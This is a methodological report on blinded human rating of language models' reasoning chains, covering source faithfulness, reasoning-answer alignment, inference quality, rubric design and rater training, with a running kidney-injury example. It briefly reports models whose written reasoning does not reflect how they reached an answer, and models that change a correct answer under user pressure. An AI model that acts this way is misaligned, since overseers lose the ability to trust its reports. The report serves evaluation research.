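# Blinded human rating of language models' reasoning: faithfulness to the source, fit between reasoning and answer, and what automatic metrics miss

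## What raters are asked to judge, and why a correct answer is not enough

In blinded human rating of reasoning, people trained in the relevant field read the steps a language model wrote on its way to an answer and score them against a rubric, a written set of dimensions, scale points and decision rules. The rating is blinded because the raters don't know which model wrote the steps. It supplements the more common measure, accuracy, which is the share of questions on which a model's final answer matches the answer on record. Accuracy is easy to compute, but it depends only on the final answer, and a model can reach a right answer by steps that misreport a document, contradict the answer or contain a bad inference.

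### The parts of an item

For each item that a rater scores, the model receives a source text to reason from, such as a clinical note, and a question about it. In mathematics problems, the question is often the only source text. The model then writes a reasoning chain, made up of steps that are usually a sentence each, and gives a final answer. A claim is one checkable assertion, and a step may contain several. For example, "creatinine doubled and blood pressure was normal" is one step with two claims. The reference answer is the one that a dataset or an expert panel records as correct. In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a survey of the field, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) call the source text and question together the "query" and the chain the "trace".

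An invented case will serve as the running example. The source text is a short hospital note: "Creatinine 1.1 on day 1 and 2.3 on day 3. Contrast given on day 1. Blood pressure was normal on day 2." Creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, so a rising level suggests kidney injury. Contrast is a dye that makes tissue easier to see on a scan, and it can harm the kidneys. The question asks for the likeliest cause of the kidney injury, and the reference answer is contrast. The model writes this chain:

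1. Creatinine rose from 1.1 to 2.3.
2. Blood pressure was low on day 2.
3. Low pressure can injure the kidney.
4. So low pressure is the likeliest cause.

Its final answer is "contrast", which matches the reference answer, so a grader scoring accuracy marks it correct. The grader checks only that word and would have given the same mark if all four steps had been about the contrast.

Reference answers can be wrong too. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, and judged 16 of the reference answers incorrect or physically defective. On such questions, a model can lose the mark despite reasoning well, or gain it by reproducing the faulty answer.

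Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, add that a model may not need to reason at all. Some benchmark questions ask for the name of a fallacy, which a model can recall from its training text. Others are multiple-choice questions in which one option is strongly associated with the question's wording. They object to accuracy as a measure mainly on practical grounds, because it gives researchers little help in finding out why a model succeeded or failed on a particular item.

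### How often right answers come with wrong steps

For *ProcessBench*, an early count of flawed solutions in mathematics, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected solutions from twelve open models in the Qwen and LLaMA families. The problems came from four datasets and ranged from grade-school to olympiad level. Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics looked for the earliest wrong step in each solution. The team kept a solution only if three annotators, out of at most five, agreed on the label, and discarded about 30% for lack of agreement.

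Among solutions with correct final answers, the annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% for GSM8K, the grade-school set. The share was 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, another olympiad-level set. Lee and Hockenmaier cite the last figure as evidence that invalid chains with correct answers are easy to find on hard problems. It represents 259 of 500 correct-answer solutions, so it doesn't measure how often wrong steps occur across everything the models wrote. The result is also from 2024, and the models tested are now old.

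Newer models still do this, though the errors often matter less. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 of the physics questions. Of the 154 solutions with a correct final answer, 24 (about 16%) contained a false step. In eight of these, the model made the error in an exploratory branch or corrected it before concluding. Seven had errors in side claims, and seven had numerical or algebraic slips that did not affect the conclusion. Only two lacked a valid argument for their answer. One of these two answered a question about whether fitting a mute raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency of a violin. The model said the frequency falls because the amplitude falls. The frequency does fall, but because the mute adds mass.

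The drop from 52% to 16% can't be read simply as progress, because the two studies differ in subject and in what they count as an error. Zheng and colleagues told annotators to count a missing justification if it affected the validity of the solution. Yeadon and colleagues did not count a plausible claim as false merely because the model left out the proof. Two teams could apply these rules to the same reasoning chains and report quite different error rates.

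Other recent work, with models as annotators, also suggests that most errors do not harm the answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traced whether erroneous steps served as premises for the final answer. According to each of two annotating models, between 89% and 90% did not. For some models, *ReasoningFlow* found more of these unused errors on multiple-choice questions and attributes this to the format. With only a few options, a model can get a molecule's structure wrong and still choose correctly. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of models reviewed solutions by the model Nemotron 3 Super to problems from a 2026 mathematics competition. The panel flagged an average of 0.99 defects per solution with a correct answer, 0.17 of them fatal, and 4.86 per solution with a wrong answer, 2.31 of them fatal.

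So accuracy is some evidence about the reasoning, at least on average, but it is a poor guide to any single chain of reasoning. All of these counts come from mathematics and science questions, which have little or no separate document to misreport, so they can't be used to estimate how often a model misreports a clinical note.

### What "faithful" can mean

Researchers use "faithful" for at least three different properties, so a study that asks raters for a single "faithfulness" score will probably get scores that mix them.

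One quality raters judge is **source faithfulness**, which is whether the source text supports what the reasoning chain attributes to it. Research on summarization and hallucination (the production of unsupported content) usually uses "faithfulness" in a similar sense. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) calls this input faithfulness and warns that many researchers confuse it with faithfulness to the model's internal process.

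Raters may also judge **reasoning-answer alignment**, which is whether the final answer is the one the chain argues for. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) uses "faithfulness" in this sense. A chain gets the top score if it supports the model's answer coherently and logically, even if that answer is wrong.

A model's reasoning and its answer can disagree in either direction. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) sorts responses into four groups by whether the reasoning chain reaches the right conclusion and whether the stated answer is right. It focuses on models that give way under pressure from a user, where the chain still reaches the right conclusion but the stated answer is now wrong. Accuracy counts these cases as ordinary failures, and it counts right answers with wrong chains as ordinary successes.

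The remaining sense is **causal faithfulness**, which is whether the chain describes what led the model to its answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) similarly defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process.

A rater can check source faithfulness by comparing the chain with the source text, and alignment by comparing the chain with the answer. But a rater can't judge from the text whether the chain is causally faithful, meaning that the model relied on those steps to reach its answer. Suppose two models print the same four steps and the same answer, but one relied on the steps and the other had determined the answer before writing them. Even an expert rater couldn't tell them apart, because the text is identical. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes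 that nobody can observe the decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies, such as altering a step to see whether the answer changes.

In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), 80 correct answers came from lists longer than the models' estimated counting capacity, and 30 of those had no actual count in the visible reasoning. One model gave up its tally at 93 and wrote "I'll settle on 198 as my count," which was the right number. A reader can see that the abandoned tally does not support the answer, but cannot tell from the text where the model got 198.

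The two properties are easy to confuse because they are related. Lee and Hockenmaier describe one use of "faithfulness" as accurate representation of the model's internal reasoning, and then infer that an answer is unfaithful if the previous steps do not support it. That inference is reasonable, because if the steps do not lead to the answer, something else presumably did. But an answer that follows perfectly from the steps may also have come from something else, so support from the steps does not show that the answer is faithful.

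**Plausibility**, or how convincing a chain is to its reader, is distinct from all of these. A fluent chain can convince a reader who has not opened the source text, and it can convince even a careful reader while misrepresenting how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg consider an explanation that is plausible but causally unfaithful possibly the worst case, since people may act on it. A more immediate danger for a rating study is that raters asked whether the reasoning is "good" will report how persuasive they found it. They need narrower questions that make them check the reasoning against the note or the previous step.

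### From four criteria to three dimensions

The third kind of failure that raters look for is a bad inference, which none of these senses of "faithful" quite covers. **Inference quality** is whether each conclusion follows from, or is well supported by, the steps before it. Source faithfulness, reasoning-answer alignment and inference quality are the three dimensions that a reader can rate from the text.

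Lee and Hockenmaier compare the many terms in use and sort them into four criteria, which overlap with the three dimensions but do not match them one for one.

| Survey criterion | What it asks of a step | Nearest rated dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | Is it factually true according to the source text and question? | Source faithfulness |
| Validity | Is it free of error, given the steps before it? | Inference quality |
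| Coherence | Have earlier steps supplied what it needs? | Inference quality; for the final answer, reasoning-answer alignment |
| Utility | Does it help the model reach the correct answer? | None |

The survey illustrates the difference between groundedness and validity with a reasoning step that wrongly gives 1965 as the year Albert Einstein died. If the source text gives 1955, the step is ungrounded. If earlier steps state that Einstein was born in 1879 and died at 76, the step is also invalid, because those premises lead to 1955. One step can fail on both counts, so a rater who finds one fault should still check for the other.

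Some researchers count a reasoning step as valid only if the previous steps entail it, while others require only that it not contradict them. In medicine, almost every sound argument would fail a strict entailment test, because "likeliest cause" is a judgement about probabilities. The definition of inference quality above therefore accepts conclusions that are well supported as well as those that strictly follow.

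Coherence is about whether a chain leaves gaps between its steps. If a chain contains "Next, we add 42 to 16" and no earlier step explains the 42, the step is incoherent, even if a reader could work out where the number came from. How large a gap is acceptable depends on the reader. The survey mentions two annotation efforts that disagreed about whether a chain must state that a part of something is present in that thing. Specialists will tend to fill in such gaps without noticing them, so coherence is likely to be the hardest of the four criteria for raters to apply consistently, even if it is folded into inference quality.

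Raters are not asked to score utility because it depends on the correct answer. Under one definition, a step is useful if it lies on a known path to the solution. Under another, its value is the chance that a model continuing from that step will reach the correct answer. With either definition, raters who scored utility would partly be scoring accuracy again, which a study can easily record separately.

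The survey acknowledges that it does not fully address human judgement, and much of its taxonomy classifies automatic metrics. Nwadike and colleagues go further and treat rubric-based judging as a fallback for when mechanical verification, such as checking arithmetic or running a proof checker, is unavailable. That seems right where such checks exist, but no proof checker can verify a statement about the most likely cause of a kidney injury, and any substitute for a careful reader there is weaker.

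### What text the raters actually see

All of this assumes that raters can read the model's reasoning, but for many leading models in late 2026 they can read only a summary. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page that covers Claude Fable 5.2, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Users can request a summary written by a different model, and the newer Claude models return no reasoning text by default. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and offers summaries on request, according to its *Reasoning models*, which focuses on GPT-5.5. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes the same arrangement for Gemini. DeepSeek, by contrast, returns the chain of thought in a separate field beside the answer, according to its *Thinking Mode*.

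A summary may be better or worse than the reasoning behind it. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) warns that summarizing can remove hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and can add unsupported claims or an appearance of coherence. Its experiments did not cover provider summaries, so it did not measure these effects there, but the risk is serious for a rating study. If a summary of the kidney case contained the statement that blood pressure was low, a rater could not tell whether the original model or the summarizer had introduced it.

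Researchers can get round this by asking the model to write out its working in the response. Yeadon and colleagues asked each model for numbered steps and a final answer in a box. Such requests need careful wording, because Anthropic warns that several Claude models may refuse prompts that try to draw their internal reasoning into the response. A written-out solution also differs from the hidden reasoning, since the model composes it for a reader and may tidy it up. But the model under study did write it, and researchers can ask every model for the same format. Comparing DeepSeek's raw chains with summaries of Claude's would have neither advantage, and any difference in the ratings might be due to the summarizer.

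## Writing the rubric: dimensions, units and scale points

After choosing the text raters will read, researchers need to decide what the raters will record about it. In the kidney case, one rater might give the whole chain 2 out of 5, while another might mark step 2 as contradicting the note and the answer as conflicting with step 4. Both may have noticed the same faults, but other people can find those faults only from the second rater's record.

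### One score or several

An overall score is quick to collect and may be enough for ranking models, but each rater has to weigh different kinds of fault against each other, and nobody else can see how. For *ROSCOE*, an early set of automatic metrics for reasoning, Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022) asked five expert annotators for both overall and detailed ratings. The overall scale ran from 1, "incomprehensible and wrong", to 5, "clear and correct", with no obvious place for a chain that is clear but wrong, or for the kidney chain, which has the right answer although its reasoning supports a different one.

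The annotators also answered nine yes/no questions about each step, on matters from grammar to arithmetic. Across 965 chains, they found repetition in 10 and hallucination in 27, but a missing step in 396. Nine questions is probably too many, because annotators have to check for the rare errors at every step and find too few of them to compare models.

Scoring dimensions separately, instead of blending them into one overall score, also lets researchers see which ratings they can trust. For *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), three blinded annotators scored 100 pairs of outputs to check a model judge. Agreement was high on four dimensions, moderate on two and low on two, and the paper describes results on the two with low agreement only in words.

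The main difficulty with separate dimensions is halo, where a rater's general impression of a text influences every score. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites research on halo in human raters going back to 1920 as a reason for having model judges score one criterion at a time. Human raters can likewise rate a whole batch of chains on one dimension before starting the next dimension, though this means reading each chain more than once.

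### The chain, the step or the claim

The best unit to rate seems to depend on the dimension. In *CQA-Eval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) had six physicians rate 300 answers to patients' questions, both as a whole and sentence by sentence. Rating by sentence raised agreement on medical correctness from 0.74 to about 0.9 but lowered agreement on relevance from 0.71 to about 0.3, on a coefficient where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement on whether the answer communicated risks was poor either way.

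Their explanation is that a rater can check a fact within one sentence, whereas relevance builds up over several sentences and no single sentence shows that a warning is missing. *LongEval* (2023) also found that raters agreed more on whether long summaries were faithful to their sources when they judged small units.

Neither study used reasoning chains, but the explanation applies to them fairly well. Source faithfulness is like correctness, so it suits a small unit. Reasoning-answer alignment is a property of the whole chain. Inference quality falls in between, since a rater judges one step but has to read everything before it.

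A step can be too large a unit for rating source faithfulness because it may contain several claims. Researchers usually split chains at sentences or blank lines, and Lee and Hockenmaier warn that step size then varies with the format a model learned in training. Suppose two models each get 10% of their claims wrong, at random. If one writes one claim per step and the other writes three, 10% of the first model's steps will contain an error, compared with about 27% of the second's (1 − 0.9³), even though the models are equally accurate. Rating individual claims avoids this problem, provided that someone splits the chains into claims before rating starts so that all raters score the same units.

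Rating an answer in smaller units takes longer. The physicians in *CQA-Eval* took 460 seconds per answer when they rated six sentences and 239 seconds when they rated the whole answer. Ratings from only three sentences correlated with the six-sentence ratings at above 0.8 and took about half the time, though some of that correlation is guaranteed if the three sentences are among the six. Sampling sentences could work for source faithfulness, but it saves less time on inference quality because the rater still has to read the earlier steps.

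### Scale points and anchors

Most of the evidence here favours short scales. Bologna and colleagues collected ratings on a five-point scale, from "disagree" to "agree", then merged the points into three. They found that fine distinctions, such as "agree" against "partially agree", introduced variability without adding value.

A five-point scale may also be of little use when nearly every text is good. In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), which evaluated a system that answers questions from retrieved documents, human ratings of faithfulness averaged 4.78 out of 5. The agreement coefficient was 0.01, which the paper attributes to the lack of variation between items rather than to real disagreement. Yes/no questions about single claims can have the same problem, but they at least produce a count of faults, which is informative even when it is low.

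A high correlation between raters isn't enough to justify a finer scale, because correlation only measures whether their scores rise and fall together. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), two experts scored the faithfulness of 50 answers anywhere between 0 and 1, and their scores correlated at 0.96. If one expert had scored every answer exactly 0.2 lower than the other, the correlation would have been perfect even though they disagreed about every answer.

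Every point on a scale needs an anchor, a written description of what earns that score. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives anchors for four five-point scales. On one, a reasoning chain gets 4 for "minor inconsistencies or slight tangents" and 3 for "some logical gaps or moderate off-topic content". Two raters could find the same gap and still disagree about whether it was minor. An anchor that names something to look for, such as a sentence in the source text that contradicts the claim, leaves less to the rater's judgment.

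Some evidence from model judges suggests that written criteria matter. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that judges marking exam answers without a rubric gave inflated scores and diverged from one another. With a rubric, small judges gave the same scores as expensive ones, but nearly all the benefit came from the official answer inside the rubric. A rubric for reasoning can't include an official chain of reasoning in the same way, because many different chains can be sound, so I expect it to help less.

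### Severity, "cannot judge" and written reasons

A rubric should separate whether a fault is present from how much it matters. Yeadon and colleagues found that in physics solutions, most false steps in chains with correct answers did not affect the conclusion. If one scale covers both questions, a rater who finds a harmless slip has to either ignore it or mark down a good argument. It is simpler to record the fault and then ask whether the chain's conclusion depends on it. Harm to a patient is a different kind of severity, and researchers running a clinical study may want to ask about it separately.

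Severity also affects how researchers combine step ratings into a result for the chain. Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, count a chain as correct only if every step is. That is a reasonable standard for short chains, but it penalizes length. If each step independently has a 1% chance of being faulty, about 5% of five-step chains and 63% of hundred-step chains will fail.

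Raters also need a "cannot judge" option. Without one, a rater who can't follow a step will probably choose the middle of the scale, which then means both "partly right" and "don't know". Raters may use the option to avoid hard items, so they should have to say why they chose it. Bologna and colleagues instead asked raters a separate question about their confidence, which keeps uncertainty out of the score but still forces a guess.

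Free-text reasons are useful but slow to write. Jacovi and colleagues required one with every annotation, and used them to monitor the annotators' work, give them feedback, and later work out why they disagreed. Annotating each reasoning step took 5 to 10 minutes. The experts for *ROSCOE*, who gave ratings on scales and answered yes/no questions, took about two and a half minutes per chain. The gap is large, though the tasks differ too much for a fair comparison.

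Asking raters for reasons only when they find a fault saves time, but it gives hurried raters an incentive to report none. Asking them to highlight the supporting words in the source text whenever they mark a claim as supported would reduce that incentive and take little extra time.

### REVEAL's labelling scheme

The dataset that Jacovi and colleagues built, called REVEAL, is a good model for a detailed rubric. Its main set has 1,002 chains with 3,360 steps, written by three older language models in answer to questions about general knowledge, sports and numerical estimation. Thirteen annotators did the labelling, normally with five labels for each judgement. They worked through the following questions:

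1. **Relevance.** Is the step relevant to answering the question? An irrelevant step doesn't make the chain incorrect.
2. **Type.** Does the step bring in new information (an attribution step), only draw an inference from the question or earlier steps (a logic step), or do both?
3. **Attribution.** For a step with new information, does a given Wikipedia paragraph support it fully, support it partially, contradict it or leave it unsupported? Annotators saw up to three paragraphs per step.
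4. **Logic.** For a step with an inference, is the inference correct?

Attribution was one task and the other questions were another, so that different people could do them. Comparing a claim with a paragraph takes close reading of a short text, while judging an inference means thinking about what the whole argument needs. Jacovi and colleagues argue that these two kinds of attention interfere with each other. Giving the tasks to different people should also limit the halo effect, because the person judging the logic hasn't just been checking the facts.

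When annotators judged logic, they assumed that all stated facts were true. One example chain gives the population of Texas as 39.53 million and that of California as 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more people. The Texas figure is wrong, but the inference is correct, so only the attribution label marks an error. If a logic step is incorrect, however, the correctness of later logic steps is undefined. Annotators therefore don't have to reason from a conclusion they have just rejected, but information about the rest of the chain is lost.

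Two parts of the scheme need changing for a study with a fixed source text. The relevance question can probably be dropped, since 98.6% of steps were relevant, although long modern chains may contain more irrelevant steps. Steps that state general knowledge are a bigger problem. In REVEAL, annotators would check a step such as "low pressure can injure the kidney" against Wikipedia, but the hospital note neither supports nor contradicts it, and a rater judging logic would assume it was true. If the model had instead written "contrast protects the kidneys", neither task would catch the error, so the rubric needs a separate flag for false background claims.

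Agreement was only moderate, even with three pilot rounds. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected coefficient, was 0.49 for attribution and 0.46 for logic. These chains averaged between three and five steps, so raters may not agree any better on long clinical chains.

### What REVEAL's annotators disagreed about

Jacovi and colleagues put a further 224 chains, 18% of the total, into a separate set called REVEAL-Open. Each had at least one step on which no more than two of the five annotators chose the same label. The researchers read these steps with the annotators' written reasons and sorted the likely causes of disagreement by hand, allowing more than one per step. The table lists the main causes, with the question each raises for a rubric.

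| Cause of disagreement | Attribution steps (199) | Logic steps (52) | What the rubric must settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background knowledge | 26% | 15% | Which unstated facts may a rater use to connect the source text to a claim? |
| Definition of the categories | 24% | – | What separates "partial" from "unsupported"? |
| Specialist knowledge | 13% | 8% | Does a fact that every specialist knows still need support? |
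| Missing hedge | 13% | – | May a step state an approximate figure as exact? |
| Unclear reference | 13% | 31% | Which reading of an ambiguous word should raters adopt? |
| Averages and ranges | 10% | – | May a step pick one value from a range? |
| Time frame | 10% | 2% | Does a statement about one time support a claim about another? |
| Calculation or units | – | 42% | Do raters check the arithmetic, and how? |
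| Bad inference earlier on | 1% | 29% | How should raters treat steps that build on it? |
| Relevance | – | 23% | Does the rubric need this question at all? |

With only 52 logic steps, the order in that column is rough. The shares cover only contested steps, so they don't measure how often these problems occur overall. Jacovi and colleagues think better instructions could have prevented some of the disagreements.

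Background knowledge is the hardest of these to settle. Some of REVEAL's annotators would not infer that an animal with prey is a predator, while others took it for granted. Specialists are likely to accept too much. A kidney doctor who reads that blood pressure was normal may accept "the kidneys were well supplied with blood" as something the note reports, though it is a medical inference. A workable rule is that ordinary word meanings and arithmetic count as support, and anything that needs domain knowledge counts as an inference. Under this rule, the note supports "creatinine roughly doubled" but not the claim about blood supply.

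Scoring individual claims instead of whole steps mostly removes the difficulty of judging "partial" support. In REVEAL, a step was partially supported if all its important information had support, and unsupported if some important information did not, so the label depended on what the annotator thought was important. Once someone has split the step into claims, raters can mark each one as supported or unsupported.

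### Whether the dimensions are really separate

Rating dimensions separately is only worth the effort if they measure different things. Pathak and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to score reasoning chains from nine open-weight models on six benchmarks. It rated each chain from 1 to 5 on faithfulness, coherence, utility and factuality. Across the 54 model-benchmark pairs, the first three dimensions correlated with each other at 0.90 to 0.98, while factuality correlated with them at only 0.35 to 0.61.

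Pathak and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean internal consistency, which is closest to what this report calls inference quality. They use "factuality" to mean that statements are accurate and grounded in the problem, which is closest to source faithfulness. Their results therefore give some support for rating source faithfulness separately. They provide little evidence about reasoning-answer alignment, because the judge counted unjustified final answers under "faithfulness".

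The very high correlations between dimensions may come from the rubric and study design rather than the reasoning chains. The rubric deducts points for unjustified leaps under faithfulness and for missing connecting logic under coherence, so one gap can lower both scores. Comparing models across benchmarks also raises the correlations, since a weak model tends to do badly on everything. The judge also gave all four scores in a single reply, so one score could influence the others (a halo effect).

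*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested this last effect on student essays with twelve model judges. Asking for each dimension in a separate call halved the halo. Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the judges' halo was worse than that of trained human raters, though the comparison remains open. Human raters may well produce similar correlations if they fill in four scales at once.

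In Pathak and colleagues' blind human check, ten annotators each scored 50 chains. They could see the reference answer but not the judge's scores. Their scores were within one point of the judge's 78% of the time, with a rank correlation of 0.73. "Within one point" is a generous standard on a five-point scale, since two raters choosing uniformly at random would meet it 52% of the time. Only one person scored each chain, so the check doesn't measure agreement between humans. The published figures also pool the four dimensions, so they don't show whether the human scores on different dimensions rose and fell together, as the judge's did.

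Researchers can test whether raters score each dimension separately by including reasoning chains with a single known fault in a pilot. If a chain's only fault is a misread blood pressure and raters also mark down its inferences, either the misreading is influencing their other scores (a halo effect) or the rubric is unclear.

### A rubric for the three dimensions

The rubric below combines these choices. It has not been tested as a whole, so it needs a pilot before use. Each dimension has three labels. The labels for source faithfulness are categories rather than points on a scale, because an invented test result can be worse than a misreported one.

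| Dimension and unit | No fault | Fault or doubt | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Source faithfulness**, for each claim about the source text | *Supported:* the text states it, or it follows by ordinary word meaning or arithmetic | *Absent:* the text neither supports nor contradicts it | *Contradicted:* the claim and the text can't both be true |
| **Inference quality**, for each step that draws a conclusion | *Holds:* the earlier steps entail the conclusion or support it well | *Overreaches:* the earlier steps give some support, but less than the conclusion needs | *Fails:* the earlier steps give no support or point the other way |
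| **Reasoning-answer alignment**, once for the whole chain | *Match:* the final answer is the one the chain argues for | *Open:* the chain doesn't settle on one answer | *Conflict:* the chain argues for a different answer |

Raters apply these decision rules:

- **General claims.** Give no source faithfulness rating to a claim about the world at large. If it is false, flag it as a background error.
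- **Numbers and times.** Accept rounding that would not change a specialist's conclusion. Mark a claim as absent if it extends a statement to days or values that the text doesn't cover.
- **Unclear wording.** Use the reading that best fits the preceding steps. If two readings fit equally well and would get different labels, choose "cannot judge".
- **Inferences.** Assume that the facts in earlier steps are true. If a step depends on an inference that fails, mark it "not rated", but continue to rate steps that don't depend on it.
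- **Strength of conclusions.** "Likeliest" and "must" need more support than "possible".
- **Calculations.** Check them with a calculator. Treat a slip as a failed inference, unless the step presents the result as something in the source text.
- **Withdrawn steps.** If the chain later retracts a step, rate it, mark it "withdrawn" and leave it out of the main count. Otherwise, as Lee and Hockenmaier point out, a model gets low scores for errors it has corrected.
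- **Severity.** Mark a fault as material if the chain's own conclusion depends on the faulty step.
- **Alignment.** Compare the final answer with the last conclusion that the chain has not withdrawn. Ignore whether the answer is correct.
- **Cannot judge.** State whether the cause is unclear wording, a topic outside the rater's expertise or a display error.
- **Reasons.** Highlight the supporting words for each supported claim, and write one sentence for each fault.

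In the kidney case, step 1 is supported. Step 2 is contradicted, and the fault is material because the chain's conclusion depends on it. Step 3 is a true general claim, so it gets no rating and no flag. Step 4 overreaches, because the earlier steps make low pressure a possible cause but don't compare it with any other. Alignment is rated a conflict, because the chain's conclusion is low pressure and the answer is contrast. Some raters will want to say that step 4 fails, so it is a useful training example.

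## Choosing and training the raters, and choosing what they rate

Even with a good rubric, some labels depend on what the rater knows. In the kidney case, anyone who can read the note can see that step 2 contradicts it, and that the answer "contrast" conflicts with a chain that supports low pressure. But to decide whether step 4 overreaches or fails, a rater must know what commonly injures kidneys and how likely each cause is in a patient like this one.

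### What domain training adds

Domain training helps raters least in judging reasoning-answer alignment, because they are mainly comparing two statements. It still helps when the wording differs, since a lay rater may not realize that "contrast nephropathy" and "kidney injury from the dye" are the same answer. Judging source faithfulness requires somewhat more domain training, because clinical notes are full of abbreviations and units.

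Raters need the most subject knowledge when they judge inference quality. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), domain experts evaluated a system that answers questions about research. One of them caught a logical inconsistency because they knew that two states exclude each other. However, the experts overlooked invented citations, and the paper suggests that they didn't know this was a common failure and had little time to check. Specialists may not know how language models go wrong, so their training should include examples of common errors.

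Domain training should also help raters notice omissions. According to *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, omissions may be especially hard to catch because the reader has to notice what is missing. The kidney chain, for example, leaves out contrast as a possible cause. A specialist who has the usual causes in mind will probably notice, but a lay reader will probably miss it because the chain's four sentences follow smoothly from one another.

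Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement, though. Bayerl and Paul (2011), in *What Determines Inter-Coder Agreement in Manual Annotations?*, pooled 96 studies in which people labelled word meanings or transcribed speech. Experts and novices both averaged 81% agreement. For transcribing the rhythm and intonation of speech, each group reached 87% on its own, but mixed groups reached only 78% because experts and novices applied different standards. A panel should therefore have members with similar backgrounds, but high agreement among them doesn't prove that they are right. Bayerl and Paul suggest three or four raters for ordinary work and five or more when quality is critical, because two people may share a blind spot.

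### Physicians and laypeople rating the same replies

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested models by altering their prompts, and also had five physicians and ten laypeople rate replies to patients' questions. The team drew 30 posts at random from r/AskDocs, an online medical forum, and collected one short reply to each post from each of three models. Every rater scored all 90 replies without knowing which model wrote them, and saw the three replies to each post in random order. Physicians and laypeople used different scales, all running from 1 to 5.

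| Mean rating | Rated by | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consistency | Physicians | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| Medical accuracy | Physicians | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Completeness | Physicians | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Trustworthiness | Laypeople | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Ease of understanding | Laypeople | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Actionability | Laypeople | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |

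The physicians' ratings of the three models differed most on completeness, which is largely a matter of omissions, and almost not at all on logical consistency. The physicians also scored the replies for urgency and potential harm, and ChatGPT did best on both. Laypeople trusted all three models about equally and found ChatGPT, the most complete, the hardest to understand. On actionability, the gap between laypeople's ratings of the best and worst models (0.71) was wider than the physicians' gap on accuracy (0.54). Afolabi and colleagues' conclusion that laypeople rated the models as comparably good is therefore true of trust but not of actionability.

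Lay raters trusted Gemini's replies more when physicians considered them more accurate (a correlation of 0.47), but this relationship was very weak for Claude (0.12) and ChatGPT (0.03). Each of these correlations comes from 30 replies. The paper reports 45 correlations, and about two would pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance. Eight did, so some of the relationships are probably real, but no single one deserves much weight.

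The study is weak evidence about what domain training adds. Because the laypeople never scored accuracy, nobody knows whether they would have scored it differently from the physicians. The physicians worked in fields such as dermatology, radiology and anaesthetics, so some probably rated questions outside their specialty. The models had instructions to be concise, so the raters read brief answers and not reasoning chains. The physicians flagged only one hallucination in 450 judgements. Either the replies contained very few or the physicians missed them, and without planted errors there is no way to tell which.

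### Preparing the panel

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Quality, readability, and information fidelity…*, a study of informed-consent texts, describe their preparation in more detail. For each of 70 rheumatology patients, they compared a consent text by the model DeepSeek-V4-pro with the one the patient's own physician had written. Different people did each job:

- **Writing the rubric.** Three rheumatologists, a physician from the quality and safety department and a pharmacist agreed on 13 items.
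- **Scoring.** Three other rheumatologists scored all 140 texts. Each had at least five years of clinical experience and three years of drafting consent forms.
- **Tracing errors.** Two further physicians compared every clinical statement with the patient's record, and a third settled disagreements.

The physicians who had written the original texts took no part in this. An author may recognize and favour their own text, and a model's developers have an interest in its scores. People who wrote the rubric pose a subtler problem, because they may rate by what they intended rather than by the rubric's wording, which other raters can't do.

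Before scoring, the three rheumatologists took part in a pilot and a two-hour training session on the study's background, procedures, definitions and scoring criteria. They practised scoring and discussed the results. In the main study, the reliability of their averaged scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.98 across the 13 items, and nine items reached the team's threshold of 0.70. Xie and colleagues don't report agreement before the training, so readers can't tell how much the session contributed.

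The training didn't make the fidelity score sensitive to unsupported statements. The scorers had the full case data, yet their median score for information fidelity was 4 for both kinds of text. The physicians tracing errors found hallucinations in 19 of the 70 model texts (27%) and in none of the others. The scorers either missed these statements or didn't think they justified a lower score. Either way, the remedy is to have raters check claims one by one rather than lengthen the training.

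For reasoning chains, a team could prepare its panel as follows:

1. **Set aside pilot chains** that won't appear in the main sample. The raters in *When support becomes dependence*, a study of chatbot replies, practised on responses that the researchers then excluded from the analysis.
2. **Have raters score alone, then discuss** each disagreement, pointing to the words that led to their label.
3. **Revise the rubric** where its wording caused the disagreement, and score a fresh batch.
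4. **Stop at a threshold set in advance.** In *Does the Medium Matter?*, five raters of student essays stopped once their reliability reached 0.80, after 22 essays and three meetings. With so few items, a panel can reach the threshold by luck, so a final batch of 20 or 30 is worth the time.
5. **Discard the pilot scores.** The raters gave them under earlier versions of the rubric, and some of them after hearing one another's opinions.
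6. **Check for drift.** The researchers behind *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* computed agreement after every 30 conversations and gave their clinicians general feedback.

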